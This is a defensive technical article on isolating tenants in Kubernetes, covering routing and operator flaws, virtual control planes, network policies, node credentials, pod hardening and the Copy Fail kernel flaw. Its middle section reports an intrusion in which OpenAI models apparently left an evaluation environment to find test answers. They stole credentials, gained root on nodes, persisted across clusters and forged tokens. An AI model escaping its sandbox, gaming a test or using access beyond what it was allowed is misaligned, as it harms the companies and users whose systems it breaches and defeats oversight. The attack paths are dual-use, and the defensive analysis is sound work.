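Istio's maintainers consider this expected behaviour (Istio, 2026). They wanted to spare administrators from approving every hostname in every namespace, and they settled the design before Kubernetes had RBAC for namespaces. Changing it now would break existing installations. They recommend moving shared clusters to the Gateway API, a newer Kubernetes standard for routing. An organisation that can't move can reserve Istio's networking objects for platform staff, or write an admission policy that limits which hostnames each tenant may claim.

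Traefik, a proxy that brings outside web traffic into a cluster, had a gap that RBAC could not have closed. By default, it rejects references to another namespace in its own object types, but Lehawany and Nobis found that it did not check references in annotations, which are free-form notes attached to standard Kubernetes objects. In one test, a victim's proxy settings added a secret API token to each request. An attacker in a different namespace referred to those settings in an annotation, and Traefik sent the token to the attacker's service. In a second test, Traefik used the victim's client certificate to connect the attacker to a protected service.

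RBAC allowed the attack because the attacker only had to create an ordinary object in its own namespace. An admission policy can check the annotation, but only if whoever writes the policy knows that the annotation exists, and Lehawany and Nobis warn that vendors may not document them all. Traefik has updated its security documentation and plans to address the problem in a future release. Some annotations can also refer to resources outside the cluster. For example, Google Cloud's traffic controller accepts one that lets a tenant refer to any certificate that the cloud project stores for its virtual machines and load balancers.

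Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in operators, which are controllers that automatically run a particular application. For example, a tenant might create one object to ask a database operator for three replicas, and the operator would create the pods, storage and passwords. Operators often have permissions in many namespaces so that they can serve many tenants. The flaw arises when a tenant can create a request in its own namespace that the operator acts on in another. Kubernetes avoids this for pods by letting them refer only to Secrets in their own namespace, but operator developers often allow references across namespaces so that users don't have to copy a Secret into each one.

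Chen and colleagues scanned the code of 2,268 operators and flagged more than 14%, or over 300, as potentially vulnerable. Automated code analysis can raise false alarms, so the true share may be lower. Developers had confirmed eight vulnerabilities by the time the paper was submitted, and the affected vendors included Red Hat and NVIDIA.

Another case appeared in June 2026 in Strimzi, an operator for the messaging system Kafka. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55225* (2026) traces it to a documented feature that lets a Kafka object specify a second namespace to watch. The operator then creates a role with full access to Secrets in the second namespace and grants it to a service account in the first. A tenant who could create Kafka objects could use this to gain access to another tenant's Secrets without any permission in that tenant's namespace.

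Trimming an operator's permissions has limits, because the operator needs some of them to work. A stronger remedy is to run a separate copy of the operator for each tenant, with permissions only in that tenant's namespace. If a tenant then names someone else's namespace, the API server refuses the operator's request. Lehawany and Nobis note that this is the recommended arrangement for Envoy Gateway, another traffic proxy, while the documentation for ingress-nginx advises against using it in multi-tenant production clusters at all. Separate copies use more memory and need more upkeep. They also have to share one definition of each object type, because those definitions apply to the whole cluster, so two tenants can't easily run incompatible versions of the same operator.

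### A control plane for each tenant

Virtual control planes avoid that conflict, because each tenant has its own API server. Zheng and colleagues, who worked at Alibaba, built an early open-source version called VirtualCluster. It runs a pod in five steps:

1. The operator of the host cluster creates an API server, controllers and a database for the tenant. The tenant gets administrator rights there and no access to the host cluster's API.
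2. The tenant submits a pod to its own API server, which stores the pod in the tenant's database.
3. A program called the syncer copies the pod to the host cluster, along with the Secrets, Services and other objects that the pod needs. It adds a prefix to the namespace's name so that two tenants can both have a namespace called "training".
4. The host cluster's scheduler chooses a node, and the kubelet there starts the pod.
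5. The syncer copies the pod's status back. The tenant sees a virtual node that stands for the real one, and an agent on the real node passes along requests for logs or a shell.

This process separates only the API. A kubelet can register with just one API server, the host cluster's, so the same kubelet starts every tenant's pods on its node. Those pods also share the node's kernel unless the operator adds a sandboxed runtime.

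vCluster, a widely used product, follows the same pattern. *Multitenant Containers as a Service (CaaS) for Clouds and Edge Clouds* (2023) describes how it copies workloads into a namespace of the underlying cluster, where a shared scheduler places them. The company behind vCluster says in its own guide that the choice of worker nodes determines the actual level of isolation.

If each tenant installed its own copy of Kubeflow and Istio behind a virtual control plane, the routing attack would reach only that tenant's users, because VirtualServices would stay in the tenant's API server and each tenant would have its own gateway. Giving a shared copy of Kubeflow its own virtual control plane would not protect its users from each other. Controllers on the host cluster also remain a risk. If the syncer copies a tenant's annotations to a host that runs one shared Traefik, the tenant may still be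 able to exploit the Traefik flaw.

The syncer is itself a controller that acts across tenants. In VirtualCluster, the host cluster stores the credentials that the syncer uses to access every tenant's control plane, along with copies of the Secrets that tenants' pods need. An attacker who takes over the host's API or the syncer can therefore reach all the tenants. The host's administrators need to protect both as carefully as the control plane of any shared cluster.

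Zheng and colleagues found that VirtualCluster slowed pod creation moderately. When a hundred tenants created 10,000 pods at once, it took about 23 seconds, compared with 18 seconds directly on the host cluster. VirtualCluster created roughly 21% fewer pods per second in most tests and 34% fewer in the worst case. At ordinary loads, the syncer added one or two milliseconds per pod. The tests used simulated nodes and excluded the time needed to download images and start containers. In practice, that extra time would make the difference less noticeable.

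Fair queuing in the syncer also kept busy tenants from blocking others. Ten tenants each submitted 900 pods at once while forty others each created ten pods one after another. The smaller tenants' pods were ready in less than two seconds on average, while the busy tenants' pods were delayed.

These tests measured speed, and Zheng and colleagues assumed that tenants' control planes were isolated from each other without trying to break that isolation. They did not consider containers safe on their own, so their design ran each pod in a Kata sandbox, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. VirtualCluster's syncer copied only built-in object types, so tenants could not use any specialized AI job schedulers that the host cluster offered.

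### Combining virtual control planes with virtual machines

In *Towards Enabling Hostile Multi-tenancy in Kubernetes*, Kanso, Oks and colleagues at Microsoft also put a separate kernel under each tenant's workloads. They presented the design at the 2025 CANOPIE-HPC workshop on containers in supercomputing. Each tenant gets a virtual control plane made with vCluster. A virtual node connects this control plane to Azure Container Instances, a Microsoft service that runs the tenant's containers in sandboxes based on virtual machines. The tenant still uses the normal Kubernetes API.

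Kyverno adds admission policies that enforce separate networks for tenants, resource limits and strict security settings on pods. In this design, an attacker who exploits a kernel bug gets control of a sandbox's kernel, but would need a second flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machines, to reach another tenant. The tenants still depend on the host cluster, Kyverno's policies and Microsoft's container service.

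Kanso and colleagues conclude from their evaluation that the design isolates tenants strongly with negligible performance overhead. Their result applies to one service, run by the cloud provider they work for. An organisation with its own machines would have to build the sandbox layer from other parts and repeat the measurements. IBM Research has demonstrated a comparable combination of open-source tools that gives each tenant its own control plane, virtual machines and network, and has used it to isolate model servers running vLLM and llm-d.

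## Stopping a compromised pod from reaching other pods and clusters

Roles, admission policies and virtual control planes limit what a tenant can do through the API server. An attacker who gets code running inside a pod can also use the pod's network connections, its credentials and, through its node, the credentials of neighbouring pods. In July 2026, an attacker used these to get from a data-processing pod to administrator access on other internal clusters at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public.

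### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attacker was a group of OpenAI models that had left an evaluation environment and were searching for the answers to their test. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacker, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

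The attacker got in through the service that processes datasets uploaded by users, whose workers ran in production Kubernetes pods. The attacker uploaded a dataset whose configuration pointed to the worker's own local files. The worker read them and returned their contents, including the pod's environment variables, which held passwords and cloud keys. A second flaw in the dataset-loading software then let the attacker run code in the pods. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, this happened on 41 workers.

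Most of the damage to isolation happened on 11 July. The times below come from *136 keys in one object*, a reading of the timeline by the IT company Everywan. The last column names a control that would have interrupted each step.

| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Read the service account token in a worker pod | Leave the token out of pods that don't need it |
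| 17:33 onwards | Used the node's cloud credentials from machines outside the company | Block pods from the instance metadata service |
| 19:53 | Created a privileged pod and gained root on its node | Refuse privileged pods |
| 19:59 | Logged in to an internal database with a fixed password from the worker's environment | Use short-lived credentials |
| 20:23–21:32 | Read the cluster's Secrets, including one that held 136 keys | Restrict who can read Secrets, and split up large ones |
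| 21:23 | Joined the node to the company's private network with a stolen key | Verify each machine's identity instead of accepting a reusable key |
| 22:43 | Used one credential to reach other clusters | Give each cluster separate credentials |

A single control might only have delayed this attacker. In *Every credential was a read* (2026), Delinea, which sells credential-management software, counts 271 actions in the phases that reached internal systems, about 1.5% of the total. Most of the rest were preparation or failed attempts, and the attacker kept trying other routes when one was closed. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026).

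The attacker took much less than its access allowed. According to Hugging Face's summary, the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared connected to the test.

### Default-deny network policy

The compromised workers could open connections that a file converter rarely needs, including connections to the metadata service, the cluster's API and public websites where the attacker left commands. Under a default-deny network policy, pods can exchange only the traffic that someone has explicitly allowed. This policy applies it to a whole Kubernetes namespace:

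```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny
  namespace: parser
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
  - Egress
```

The empty `podSelector` matches every pod in the namespace. The policy covers inbound and outbound traffic and allows none, so the administrator has to add narrower policies for the connections each workload needs. In the company with four workloads, the parser would get outbound access to the storage system and to the DNS server, which turns names into addresses, but no inbound access. The model server would accept connections only from the gateway that handles customers' requests. This protects the server even if its software doesn't require a password.

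Network policies, like RBAC rules, can only add permissions. If any policy covering a pod allows all outbound traffic, the pod can send anything, even if a default-deny policy also covers it. When both pods in a connection are under default deny, the sender needs an outbound rule and the receiver needs an inbound one.

The API server stores network policies, and the network plugin enforces them. On each node, the plugin looks up the current addresses of the pods that match a policy and installs filters in the node's kernel. Some plugins don't enforce policies, so an administrator should try a forbidden connection from a temporary pod to check that it fails.

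An attacker with root on a node can remove the filters there. Filters on other nodes still work, but they match senders by address, and the attacker can send traffic from the address of any pod on the compromised node. Most plugins also don't filter traffic for pods that use the node's network instead of a private one.

Outbound rules would probably have blocked several of the attacker's channels at Hugging Face, such as the text-sharing sites from which it loaded programs. They might not have blocked another channel that OpenAI describes, in which a script on the compromised workers fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on Hugging Face. The workers presumably needed access to Hugging Face's platform, and a network policy filters traffic by address and port, so it can't allow one dataset and block another at the same address.

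### The service account token in the pod

At 10:10 on 11 July, the attacker read the token that Kubernetes had placed in the worker pod. A program that only converts files doesn't need to call the Kubernetes API, so its pod can usually run without the token by setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. Everywan suggests starting with the pods that open strangers' files and using `kubectl auth can-i --list` to see what their accounts can do.

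A pod's service account token typically expires after about an hour, and the API server rejects it sooner if the pod no longer exists. This helps only against an attacker who has lost access to the pod. The kubelet replaces the token before it expires, and an attacker who still runs code in the pod can read each replacement, so the account's permissions matter more than the token's lifetime.

The published accounts differ on whether the attacker used the worker's own token to read Secrets. OpenAI says the attacker used it to read the Secret that later gave access to other clusters. Delinea, following Hugging Face's timeline, says the attacker read Secrets using root access on a node and tokens obtained for other service accounts. If OpenAI is right, the worker's service account had a permission that the worker almost certainly didn't need.

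### Blocking the instance metadata service

On a cloud machine, the instance metadata service is available at 169.254.169.254, an address that works only from that machine. Programs use the service to look up the machine's name and location, and to get temporary credentials for the cloud role assigned to the machine. A pod's requests pass through its node, so the service handles them as if they came from the node itself. The pod can therefore get the node's credentials, even if the pod has no permissions of its own.

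Hugging Face's dataset loader kept a list of permitted web addresses, and Delinea recounts that it refused the attacker's first attempts to make it fetch the metadata address. Once the attacker could run code in the pod, that code bypassed the list by contacting the address directly. A network-level block would have applied to requests from both the loader and the attacker's code.

An administrator can block the address with an outbound network policy. Taylor (2025), in *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods*, gives one that allows DNS and then all addresses except this one:

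```yaml
egress:
- to:
  - ipBlock:
      cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
      except:
      - 169.254.169.254/32
```

This blocks the metadata address but leaves the rest of the internet open. Allowing the parser to reach only a short list of destinations would be safer. The exception works only if no other policy allows the metadata address, because a pod can send any traffic that at least one of its policies allows.

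On AWS, an administrator can also change the metadata service's settings. Its newer version, IMDSv2, requires callers to request a session token before they can read anything, but code running in a pod can request one too. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) identifies IMDSv2 as the version the Hugging Face attacker used. The more useful setting is the hop limit, which controls how many network steps the reply containing the token can take. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches the node but expires before the node can forward it to a pod.

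The hop limit doesn't stop pods that use the node's own network, because the reply reaches them without an extra hop. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* points out that some system pods run this way, and that others depend on the metadata service and can fail when an administrator blocks it. For example, Amazon's disk storage driver can get most of what it needs from the Kubernetes API, but a few features still require the metadata service. Administrators should therefore try the block on a test cluster first.

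Rancher's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns that pods can reach the metadata service by default on the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon has restricted this access on newer nodes by giving managed node groups that run Amazon Linux 2023 a default hop limit of 1, though a custom launch template can raise it. Older or customised groups may still let pods reach the service. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* recommends starting a throwaway pod and confirming that it can't reach the credentials. After the intrusion, Hugging Face blocked all its pods from reaching the service.

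### A cloud identity for each workload

Some pods use the node's credentials for legitimate work, such as reading files from cloud storage. Before blocking the metadata service, the administrator has to give them another way to get credentials. Workload identity ties a cloud role to a Kubernetes service account, and usually works like this:

1. The administrator creates a cloud role for one workload and specifies which service account can use it.
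2. The kubelet gives the pod a short-lived token that the cluster has signed for use with the cloud provider.
3. The pod sends the token to the provider, which checks the signature, the expiry time and the name of the service account.
4. The provider returns temporary credentials for that role.

The company's parser could then have a role that lets it read uploads and write converted files, while the model server has one that lets it read only the weights. A compromised parser would still expose the uploads its role can read, but it would not automatically give the attacker the model weights or whatever else the node's role can access.

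Workload identity also removes the need for many fixed passwords and cloud keys. Hugging Face's workers had such credentials in their environment variables, so the first flaw exposed them before the attacker had run any code. With workload identity, a file-reading bug might still expose a token, but the token would expire. Creating and maintaining a role for each workload adds administrative work. According to ZenML, Hugging Face's fixes included moving to workload identity wherever the company had not already adopted it.

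Limits on the node's cloud role restricted the attacker. Delinea reports that the role's policy denied every attempted call that would have changed cloud resources. The attacker had marked the destructive calls as dry runs, which test permissions without making changes, so they would have done no damage anyway, but the denials show that the role did not allow those changes. However, the node's credentials also gave the attacker an identity inside the Kubernetes cluster.

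### Why one node's identity exposes all its pods

Trinh and Nguyen (2023), in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service*, explained this route three years before the intrusion. They worked at the security firm Calif and were trying to get further from a compromised pod in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS. Their test cluster had one node with two pods on it. One pod had minimal permissions, and the other used a service account with full control of the cluster. They went from the first to the second in four steps:

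1. They requested the node's cloud credentials from inside the weaker pod.
2. They exchanged these for an EKS token, which the API server accepted as the node's identity.
3. They looked up the other pod on the node and its service account.
4. They asked the API server for a token for that account, specifying the pod that used it.

The API server issued the token, and Trinh and Nguyen had full control of the cluster.

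In Kubernetes, a protection called NodeRestriction lets a kubelet change only its own node's record and the pods assigned to that node. But the kubelet also has to obtain service account tokens for those pods to place in their containers. An attacker with the node's credentials can make the same token requests, and the API server can't distinguish them from the kubelet's. This exposes every pod on the node, even one with strict network policies and no flaws of its own.

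An attacker can use a node's credentials to gain permissions that the node itself lacks. OpenAI describes one model that used a Hugging Face node's credentials to look at the node and its pod. The API server refused its requests for Secrets and wider lists. Another attempt succeeded by requesting tokens for the storage driver, the software that connects storage volumes to pods. According to Delinea, these tokens were valid for 24 hours, and the driver's role let it create pods anywhere in the cluster.

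Removing all the node role's cloud permissions would not have closed this route, because EKS identifies the role making a request and looks up its Kubernetes permissions separately. Trinh and Nguyen found no practical way to stop a node's cloud credentials from working as a cluster identity, since nodes need that identity. They recommended blocking pods from the metadata service and moving untrusted workloads to separate nodes. They also advised restricting internet access to the cluster's API, which EKS allowed by default in 2023. This restriction matters because temporary credentials can work from anywhere, and the Hugging Face attacker used the node's credentials from outside machines.

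Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has by default restricted the audiences for which a node can request tokens. An audience is the service meant to accept a token, such as the Kubernetes API or a cloud provider. As trackr.live explains, this limits where an attacker can use a stolen node identity, but not which service accounts on the node they can choose. Nearly every pod has a token for the Kubernetes API, so the restriction probably wouldn't have stopped the request for the storage driver's token.

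An attacker can also gain full control by starting from an account with fewer permissions. Later in 2023, Trinh and Nguyen did this with cert-manager, a common add-on that obtains certificates for websites. Its account could create pods, so they used it to start a new pod with the service account of a built-in controller that manages cluster roles, and then gave themselves full permissions. To judge the risk on a node, an administrator has to consider what each account there can do directly and what further access an attacker could gain through it.

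### From a node's identity to root on the node

A node's identity lets an attacker make API requests as the node but not run commands on it. At Hugging Face, the attacker used the storage driver's token to create a privileged pod with the node's file system mounted, and from this pod it gained root on the node. It then set up copies of its tools on eleven nodes. The copies restarted one another, so deleting individual pods would not have removed the attacker.

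An admission rule could have rejected the pod. Kubernetes' built-in check, set to the `baseline` level of the Pod Security Standards, rejects pods that run privileged containers or mount the node's files. Hugging Face had no policy that rejected such pods. Its first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), lists stricter admission controls among the measures it took in response.

The rule needs to cover system namespaces as well as tenants'. Storage drivers and network plugins often need privileged access, so administrators tend to exempt their namespaces. An attacker who can create pods in any namespace could then run a privileged pod in an exempt one. Administrators can prevent this by allowing only specific system components to be privileged and by removing pod creation from the storage driver's role. Hatagale argues that a storage driver should never be able to create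 pods across the cluster.

OpenAI describes another route to root, in which the attacker used a token and kubelet access to enter a privileged workload. If that workload was already running, a rule that checks new pods would not have stopped the attacker. Administrators therefore also have to restrict who can run commands in existing pods and keep privileged components to a minimum. An attacker may also reach root through a bug in the node's kernel, which the next section covers.

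### Keeping untrusted pods on a few nodes

Because a node's identity exposes the pods on that node, placement determines how many pods one compromised workload puts at risk. Suppose a cluster has 40 nodes and 60 untrusted pods, and each pod lands on a random node. The chance that a particular node gets none of them is (39/40)^60, or about 22%. The expected number of nodes with at least one untrusted pod is:

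40 × (1 − (39/40)^60) ≈ 31

If the cluster also has 200 trusted pods, with five on each node, about 156 of them share a node with untrusted code. The Kubernetes scheduler generally tries to spread load rather than place pods at random, so 60 small pods could easily end up on more than 31 nodes.

An administrator can instead reserve a group of four nodes, called a node pool, for the 60 untrusted pods. This exposes at most four nodes, and none of the 200 trusted pods has to share a node with an untrusted one. Each node in the pool has to run about 15 untrusted pods. If each pod needed a quarter of a node, the pool would need 15 nodes, which is still about half the number that random placement would expose.

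Kubernetes needs two settings to maintain this separation. A taint is a mark on a node that keeps away any pod without a matching toleration. Tainting the four nodes keeps trusted pods out of the pool. A toleration only gives a pod permission to use the tainted nodes, though, and the scheduler could still put it elsewhere. The untrusted pods therefore also need a node selector, which restricts them to nodes with a certain label. If the administrator has given the four nodes the label and taint used here, the relevant part of an untrusted pod's file looks like this:

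```yaml
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  nodeSelector:
    node-restriction.kubernetes.io/pool: untrusted
  tolerations:
  - key: pool
    operator: Equal
    value: untrusted
    effect: NoSchedule
```

Tenants who write their own pod files can leave out the selector or add a toleration for another pool, so admission policy should add the correct settings and reject others. The pool's node label should start with `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/`. NodeRestriction stops a kubelet from changing labels with that prefix, so an attacker with a node's identity can't relabel the node to attract pods meant for another pool.

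Separate node pools leave a gap because network plugins, storage drivers and monitoring agents often run a pod on every node and tolerate all taints. If one of these pods has broad permissions, an attacker in the untrusted pool can request its token. Moving Hugging Face's dataset workers to separate nodes would not have helped much if the storage driver ran there with the same role. The administrator has to check the permissions of every system component in the pool.

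The untrusted pods are still exposed to one another. If a node runs 15 of them, an attacker in one who obtains the node's identity can request tokens for the other 14 and for the system pods. If the tenants in the pool distrust one another, each needs either its own nodes or a sandboxed runtime with the metadata service blocked. A sandbox alone isn't enough if code inside it can still fetch the node's credentials over the network.

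### Credentials that join clusters together

With root on a node and tokens for other accounts, the attacker read the cluster's Secrets for more than an hour. One production Secret held 136 keys, and Hugging Face traced everything that followed to that Secret. Kubernetes grants access to a Secret as a whole, so anyone allowed to read one of those keys could read them all. Encrypting the database that stores Secrets would not have kept the attacker from reading them, because the API server decrypts a Secret before returning it to an authorised caller.

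One of the 136 keys could be used to add new machines to Hugging Face's private network, which runs on Tailscale's software. Tailscale (2026) says the key was reusable and meant for machines that automatically test code. The attacker copied it to external sandboxes and enrolled 181 machines over several days, each with the network access of a test machine. OpenAI reports that the attacker used this access to get around network restrictions on Hugging Face's code repositories.

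Cluster network policies wouldn't have prevented the enrolments, because the outside machines were not pods. Tailscale recommends workload identity instead. A test machine gets a short-lived signed token from its cloud provider, and Tailscale checks the token before admitting the machine, so there is no permanent key to steal. Tailscale concedes that too few customers use this feature and that it should have made the safer choice more obvious. Where an organisation still needs a key, Tailscale advises a single-use key that grants little access.

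The Secret also held the credential for an internal connector, a service through which Hugging Face's staff and systems reached its clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for many clusters and had put it in `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted access that RBAC can't limit. Anyone who held the credential was therefore an administrator of every cluster that accepted it.

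The accounts differ on how much access this gave the attacker. According to Delinea, Hugging Face found that the attacker had administrator access to two clusters within one second, then reached most of the others that accepted the credential. OpenAI says the connector listed about 54 clusters, but it confirms administrator-level access, which it describes as read-only, to only one connected cluster and the creation of a privileged pod in another. In both accounts, the attacker moved from one cluster to others less than 13 hours after first running code in a worker pod.

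Hugging Face has since given each cluster its own connector credential, so the other clusters' API servers should now reject a credential stolen for one cluster. The connector's permissions also have to be narrow, so that someone who steals its credential for a cluster doesn't automatically become an administrator there. If the connector stores all the credentials in one place, an attacker who takes it over can still use them all. The company has to protect the connector more carefully as it serves more clusters.

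The attacker also stole a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, which let it make valid tokens without requesting them from the company's systems. In August, Delinea reported, based on Hugging Face's timeline, that the attacker had used the forged tokens only to read its own private datasets. OpenAI's later report describes a more serious use, the download of a 731 MB private file from a user's account. A signing key should stay in a hardware module or a cloud key service that signs tokens without releasing the key. As trackr.live notes, a workload with unlimited permission to request signatures could still obtain any token, so a separate service should check each request before signing.

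Hugging Face replaced the tokens and credentials throughout its infrastructure, including in clusters the attacker had not accessed, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. Delinea attributes the scale of this work to credentials that were long-lived, shared and stored together. Hugging Face couldn't establish where each stolen copy might still work, so it had to replace them all.

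## Restricting ordinary containers, and what restriction cannot stop

At Hugging Face, the attacker gained root on a node by creating a privileged pod. Kubernetes can refuse such pods and remove privileges from the pods it accepts. These restrictions add almost no computing overhead, but the node's kernel enforces nearly all of them. Most of the restrictions did not block Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that researchers published in April 2026.

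### The three Pod Security Standards levels

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* set out three levels of strictness for pods.

| Level | What it refuses | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Nothing | System components that trusted administrators run |
| Baseline | Privileged containers; use of the node's network, process list, shared memory or disk; unsafe kernel settings | Ordinary applications |
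| Restricted | Everything Baseline refuses, plus running as root, nearly all capabilities, and a missing seccomp filter | Security-critical applications and less trusted users |

An administrator chooses the level by labelling a Kubernetes namespace, for example with `pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce: restricted`. An unlabelled namespace gets the cluster's default, which is Privileged unless someone has changed it. The check applies to new pods, but a trial run of the label command lists existing pods that would fail. In the Kubernetes documentation's example, even Baseline produces warnings about several system pods, including kube-proxy, which directs traffic for Services on each node. The cluster needs these pods, so restricted pods still run alongside more privileged ones.

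Baseline can break AI software written for a dedicated machine. PyTorch passes training data between processes through shared memory, and containers often get only 64 MB of it. A common workaround is to use the node's shared memory, which Baseline blocks. A memory-backed volume mounted at `/dev/shm` solves the problem without weakening isolation. Jobs that read datasets or libraries directly from the node's disk also fail and need a storage volume instead.

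### Restrictions on a single container

The following settings would suit the parser that unpacks customers' uploads. They meet the Restricted level and add a read-only file system and a user namespace, which no level requires.

```yaml
spec:
  hostUsers: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 1000
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: parser
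    image: registry.example/parser:1.4
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    volumeMounts:
    - name: scratch
      mountPath: /tmp
  volumes:
  - name: scratch
    emptyDir: {}
```

**Running as non-root.** LearnKube's *From Linux Primitives to Kubernetes Security Contexts* (2025) explains that Kubernetes runs a container as whichever user its image specifies, which is often root. The kernel treats root in an ordinary container as the same user as root on the node, so an attacker who reaches the node's files through a badly configured mount can change them. Running the container as another user prevents this, but it breaks notebooks whose users install system packages and jobs that write to volumes owned by root. Setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` also disables programs such as `su`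 and `sudo`, which run as root no matter who starts them.

**Dropping capabilities.** Baseline lets a pod add any of 13 capabilities, while Restricted makes it drop all capabilities and lets it add back only the one for using low-numbered network ports. For example, this stops an attacker from forging network packets to impersonate a neighbouring pod. Restricted can break some GPU profilers, which ask for broad administrative capabilities, and software for fast interconnects, which often needs the capability to lock memory in place.

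Without a **seccomp** filter, a container can make all of Linux's roughly 350 system calls, according to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*. The `RuntimeDefault` setting applies the container runtime's own filter, which blocks calls that ordinary applications rarely need. The filter breaks some debugging tools. It also breaks the built-in sandbox of Chromium, the browser that many AI agents control, because that sandbox creates its own Linux namespaces. People often respond by turning off the sandbox, which makes it easier for a malicious page to take over the pod.

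Evidence from Google Cloud suggests that these two restrictions work. A kernel flaw, CVE-2026-23111, let attackers gain root on nodes in its standard clusters. Clusters in its stricter Autopilot mode were safe by default, but could become vulnerable if a customer turned off seccomp or allowed the network administration capability.

A **read-only root file system** stops an attacker from replacing the application's files or saving tools among them. AI software often writes downloaded models and compiled GPU code to its home directory, so it may crash on startup if that directory is read-only. The usual fix is to mount a writable volume there, which also gives an attacker somewhere to save files. The restriction makes tampering harder but does not stop code that runs entirely in memory.

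### User namespaces in the current release

A Linux user namespace gives a container its own set of user IDs. The container's root user might be user 200,000 on the node, which has no special rights there. The kubelet gives each pod a separate range of the node's user IDs, so a process that escapes from one pod doesn't own another pod's files.

Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that the feature was stable in v1.36, and it remains so in v1.37, the current release. It is available by default, but a pod has to opt in with `hostUsers: false`. It is separate from the beta option in v1.37 that runs the node's own components as an ordinary user.

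User namespaces suit notebooks well because users can install system packages as root without being root on the node. Kubernetes therefore drops the Restricted level's non-root checks for pods that use them. Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* says the feature would have blocked several vulnerabilities rated high or critical.

In practice, user namespaces need Linux 6.3 or later and a recent container runtime. A pod with a user namespace can't mount NFS volumes, the network storage that many AI teams use for datasets and home directories. It also can't use the node's network, which some multi-node training jobs use. Kubernetes' *KEP-5607* proposes lifting the network limit.

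Older designs had to change the owner of every file in a volume before the pod could start, which was slow for large datasets. The kernel now translates owner IDs when it mounts the volume, so startup time no longer depends on the number of files.

### How Copy Fail crossed between containers

Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori reported Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. Developers fixed it in the main kernel on 1 April, and Theori published it on 29 April with a working exploit. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, according to Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*.

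The flaw involves the page cache, the part of memory where Linux keeps the contents of files it has recently read. When another process reads the same file, the kernel uses the cached copy, which is much faster than reading from disk. Linux namespaces do not divide this cache, so all containers on a node share it.

Containers often read the same files because images consist of layers, and the runtime stores each layer only once on a node. If a parser and a model server both use the same Python base image, their Python files come from the same layer, and the node usually caches only one copy of them. This sharing is normally safe because a container gets a private copy of an image file before changing it.

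Copy Fail bypassed that step. The kernel lets ordinary programs use its encryption code through a special kind of socket, a channel for passing data. A 2017 change let this code use its output area as scratch space. An attacker could make that area part of a cached file they were only allowed to read. The kernel then wrote four bytes chosen by the attacker into the cached copy, without checking permissions or making a private copy. By repeating the write, the attacker could replace a whole program in memory without changing the file on disk.

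An attacker in an ordinary pod could use this to take over a privileged one. If the two pods share an image layer and the privileged pod regularly runs a program from it, the attacker can change the cached program. The next time the privileged pod runs it, the attacker's code runs with that pod's privileges. The blog post *copy.fail* describes such an attack through kube-proxy on Talos Linux, an operating system made for Kubernetes. Kube-proxy ran a program from the shared layer every few seconds and had access to the node's disks.

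Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail* that the images only need to share a layer, not a name or owner. An attacker with permission to create pods in one namespace could start from the victim's base image and request the victim's node. RBAC would allow this because the attacker never touches the victim's objects. Im also gained control of an Amazon EKS node by a different route that didn't require a privileged pod with a shared layer.

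### Which systems were affected, and what stopped the attack

The flaw was present in Linux kernels from version 4.14, released in 2017, until the fixes in 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0. James (2026) noted in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list on the day of disclosure, that kernel series older than 6.18 had no fix yet. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* lists successful attacks on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16. Three of the four ran one of those older series. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) reports that the flaw also affected Amazon's SageMaker service and ready-made machine images for deep learning.

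The Restricted level did not block Copy Fail. DevOps Daily's *CVE-2026-31431 Copy Fail* reports tests in which a non-root pod with no capabilities and the default seccomp filter could open the encryption socket on every distribution tried. The default filters allowed this type of socket because it was considered a normal feature.

| Measure | Effect on Copy Fail |
|---|---|
| Non-root user, no capabilities | None, because the flaw requires neither root nor capabilities |
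| `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` | Stops the attacker from becoming root through `su`, but not from changing cached files |
| Read-only root file system | None, because the kernel makes the change without checking permissions |
| Default seccomp filter at disclosure | None |
| User namespace | Keeps root in the container from being root on the node, but leaves the cache shared |
| Custom seccomp rule against the socket | Blocks the usual way to open it, but not an older one |
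| AppArmor or SELinux rule | Blocks both ways, if the node enforces the rule |
| Disabling the encryption module | Works only if the module is not built into the kernel |
| Patched kernel | Removes the flaw |
| gVisor or a virtual machine | Keeps the attacker away from the node's page cache |

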